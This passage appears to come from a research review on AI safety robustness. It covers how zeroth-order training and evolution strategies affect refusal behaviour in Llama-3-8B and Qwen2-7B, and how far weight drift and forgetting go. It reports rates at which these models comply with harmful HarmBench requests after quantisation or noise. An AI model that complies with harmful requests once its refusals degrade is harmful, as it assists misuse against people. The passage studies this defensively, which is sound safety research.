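For small noise, the expected fragility is about $\frac{\rho^2}{2}\mathrm{tr}(H)$, the same quantity as in the flat-minimum argument. The paper proves that if gradient training reaches a point where the gradient of $f$ is zero, one sufficiently small zeroth-order step lowers the expected fragility. Similarly, the zeroth-order method in the earlier two-weight example kept moving where gradient descent had stopped.

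The proof is flawed because it uses an upper bound on the noise of the gradient estimate that shrinks to zero with $\beta$, but for a linear loss the estimate doesn't depend on $\beta$. The conclusion should still hold with a different bound on the step size, because it only requires the noise to be finite. Whether 100 gradient updates get close enough to a zero gradient is a separate question.

The tests used Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. For Llama-3-8B, this is how often the model complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, according to HarmBench's own classifier:

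| Change to the model | Original | Gradient training | Then zeroth-order, all layers | Then zeroth-order, selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 14.0% | 12.3% |
| Weight noise, level 2 | 16.7% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Activation noise, 8% | 20.3% | 15.3% | 14.4% | 13.7% |
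| Activation noise, 10% | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.7% | 19.9% |

Gradient training accounts for most of the improvement. The zeroth-order updates reduced compliance by at most 2.3 points in this table. The quantisation results are consistent with a test of 300 requests, so that is about seven answers. A second classifier measured a larger reduction with 4-bit weights and activations, from 25.0% to 17.7% after updates to the selected layers.

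The updates to all layers hardly changed the model. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell from 9.4069 to 9.4067, and all three safety measures stayed the same at weight noise level 2. Such a small change can still alter how individual weights round during quantisation, so the gain with 4-bit weights could be partly due to chance.

On Qwen2-7B, gradient training cut compliance from 29.7% to 11.0%, and the zeroth-order updates that followed did not change it. The zeroth-order updates reduced compliance from 8.7% to 7.7% with 4-bit weights and from 13.9% to 11.7% with 15% activation noise. At one level of weight noise, they raised it from 13.3% to 13.9%.

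Liu and colleagues also compared ten zeroth-order updates with ten extra gradient updates, and report that average compliance was lower after the zeroth-order updates under every change they tested. Choosing layers by sensitivity generally worked better than choosing them with two standard scores for deciding which weights to remove from a network. They didn't compare against sharpness-aware minimisation, which uses gradients to find flat minima. The zeroth-order stage added 13% to the training time and used about a third of the memory.

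The study sends the model harmful requests but doesn't search for wordings that get past its refusals, so it doesn't test jailbreaks. It alters the model with random noise or ordinary compression, rather than searching for the most damaging change as an attacker would. The results modestly support the idea that zeroth-order training protects against weight noise, but they don't show whether it protects against hostile prompts.

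### Forgetting after fine-tuning with an evolution strategy

Safety behaviour also has to survive later training on other tasks. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* that a model can lose earlier abilities while learning a new one through an evolution strategy. They used Qiu and colleagues' method with 30 copies of the model per update, and compared it with the reinforcement-learning method GRPO.

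A model with 1.5 billion weights learned the Countdown number puzzle about as well with the evolution strategy (53.0% accuracy) as with GRPO (56.4%). With the evolution strategy, its progress on Countdown had nearly stopped after about 200 updates, but its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short descriptions, kept falling, to about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, that accuracy stayed stable. After 500 updates, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about a thousand times as far from their starting point as GRPO had.

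Abdi and colleagues measured forgetting with only one model and, as they acknowledge, on only one older task, HellaSwag. That task doesn't involve refusals, so the result raises the possibility that safety behaviour deteriorates but doesn't show that it does.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trace this long move to random drift in directions that hardly affect the score, which builds up as a random walk. With $d$ weights, $N$ copies per update and step size $\alpha$, the expected squared distance after $T$ updates is:

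$$\mathbb{E}\|\theta_T - \theta_0\|^2 \approx \frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

Their main model has about 4 billion weights, and they used 30 copies and a step size of 0.00075. The formula gives a distance of about 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO's distances at the same stages of training were 1.0 and 1.8.

A large change to a model's weights need not do much harm if most of it is in directions that have little effect on performance. Hoy and colleagues mixed the weights produced by GRPO and the evolution strategy in different proportions and found no sharp drop in accuracy on the trained tasks. Over the same distance, moving the weights in GRPO's direction damaged general abilities faster than moving them in the evolution strategy's, but the evolution strategy moved them much further. After training on four tasks in turn, the evolution strategy's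 model had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% accuracy on MMLU, while GRPO's had risen to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, the evolution strategy's model gained 2.2 points and GRPO's lost 1.3.

The two studies differ on which method learns better. GRPO won seven of Abdi and colleagues' eight comparisons, including one by 22 points. In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, the evolution strategy did better on all four tasks after 300 updates and on three of them after 100. These results are closer to what Qiu and colleagues reported. Both studies tuned or chose settings differently, so neither result is conclusive.

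They agree more closely on forgetting, which worsens with continued training. In Hoy and colleagues' sequence of tasks, 300 updates per task caused clear losses on earlier tasks. They describe training with 100 updates per task as comparatively stable, but average accuracy on Countdown still fell from 74.5% to 64.9% by the end. In a single run with a second model, accuracy on Countdown fell from 37.4% to 20.3%, while GRPO's rose from 37.8% to 40.3%.

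Qiu and colleagues found that an evolution strategy changed a model's outputs less than GRPO did when training it to give short answers. Hoy and colleagues saw the same after training on Countdown alone. Over the whole sequence of tasks, however, the evolution strategy's average change on the other tasks was 53% as large as its change on the task being trained, compared with 23% for GRPO. These ratios varied widely across three runs.

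Neither study tested refusals, but the random walk in the weights could weaken them. This drift resembles the weight noise that made Llama-3-8B comply with more harmful requests. If the score measures only puzzle answers, it would not correct drift that weakens refusals. Including harmful requests in the score and rewarding refusals would favor weights that preserve refusals, though only for the kinds of request included.

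Stopping once the model has learned the new task, taking smaller steps or using more copies would also limit the drift. By the formula, raising the number of copies from 30 to the 2,048 used in EGGROLL's mathematics experiments would make the random walk about eight times shorter for the same step size and number of updates. But each update would require 68 times as many evaluations.
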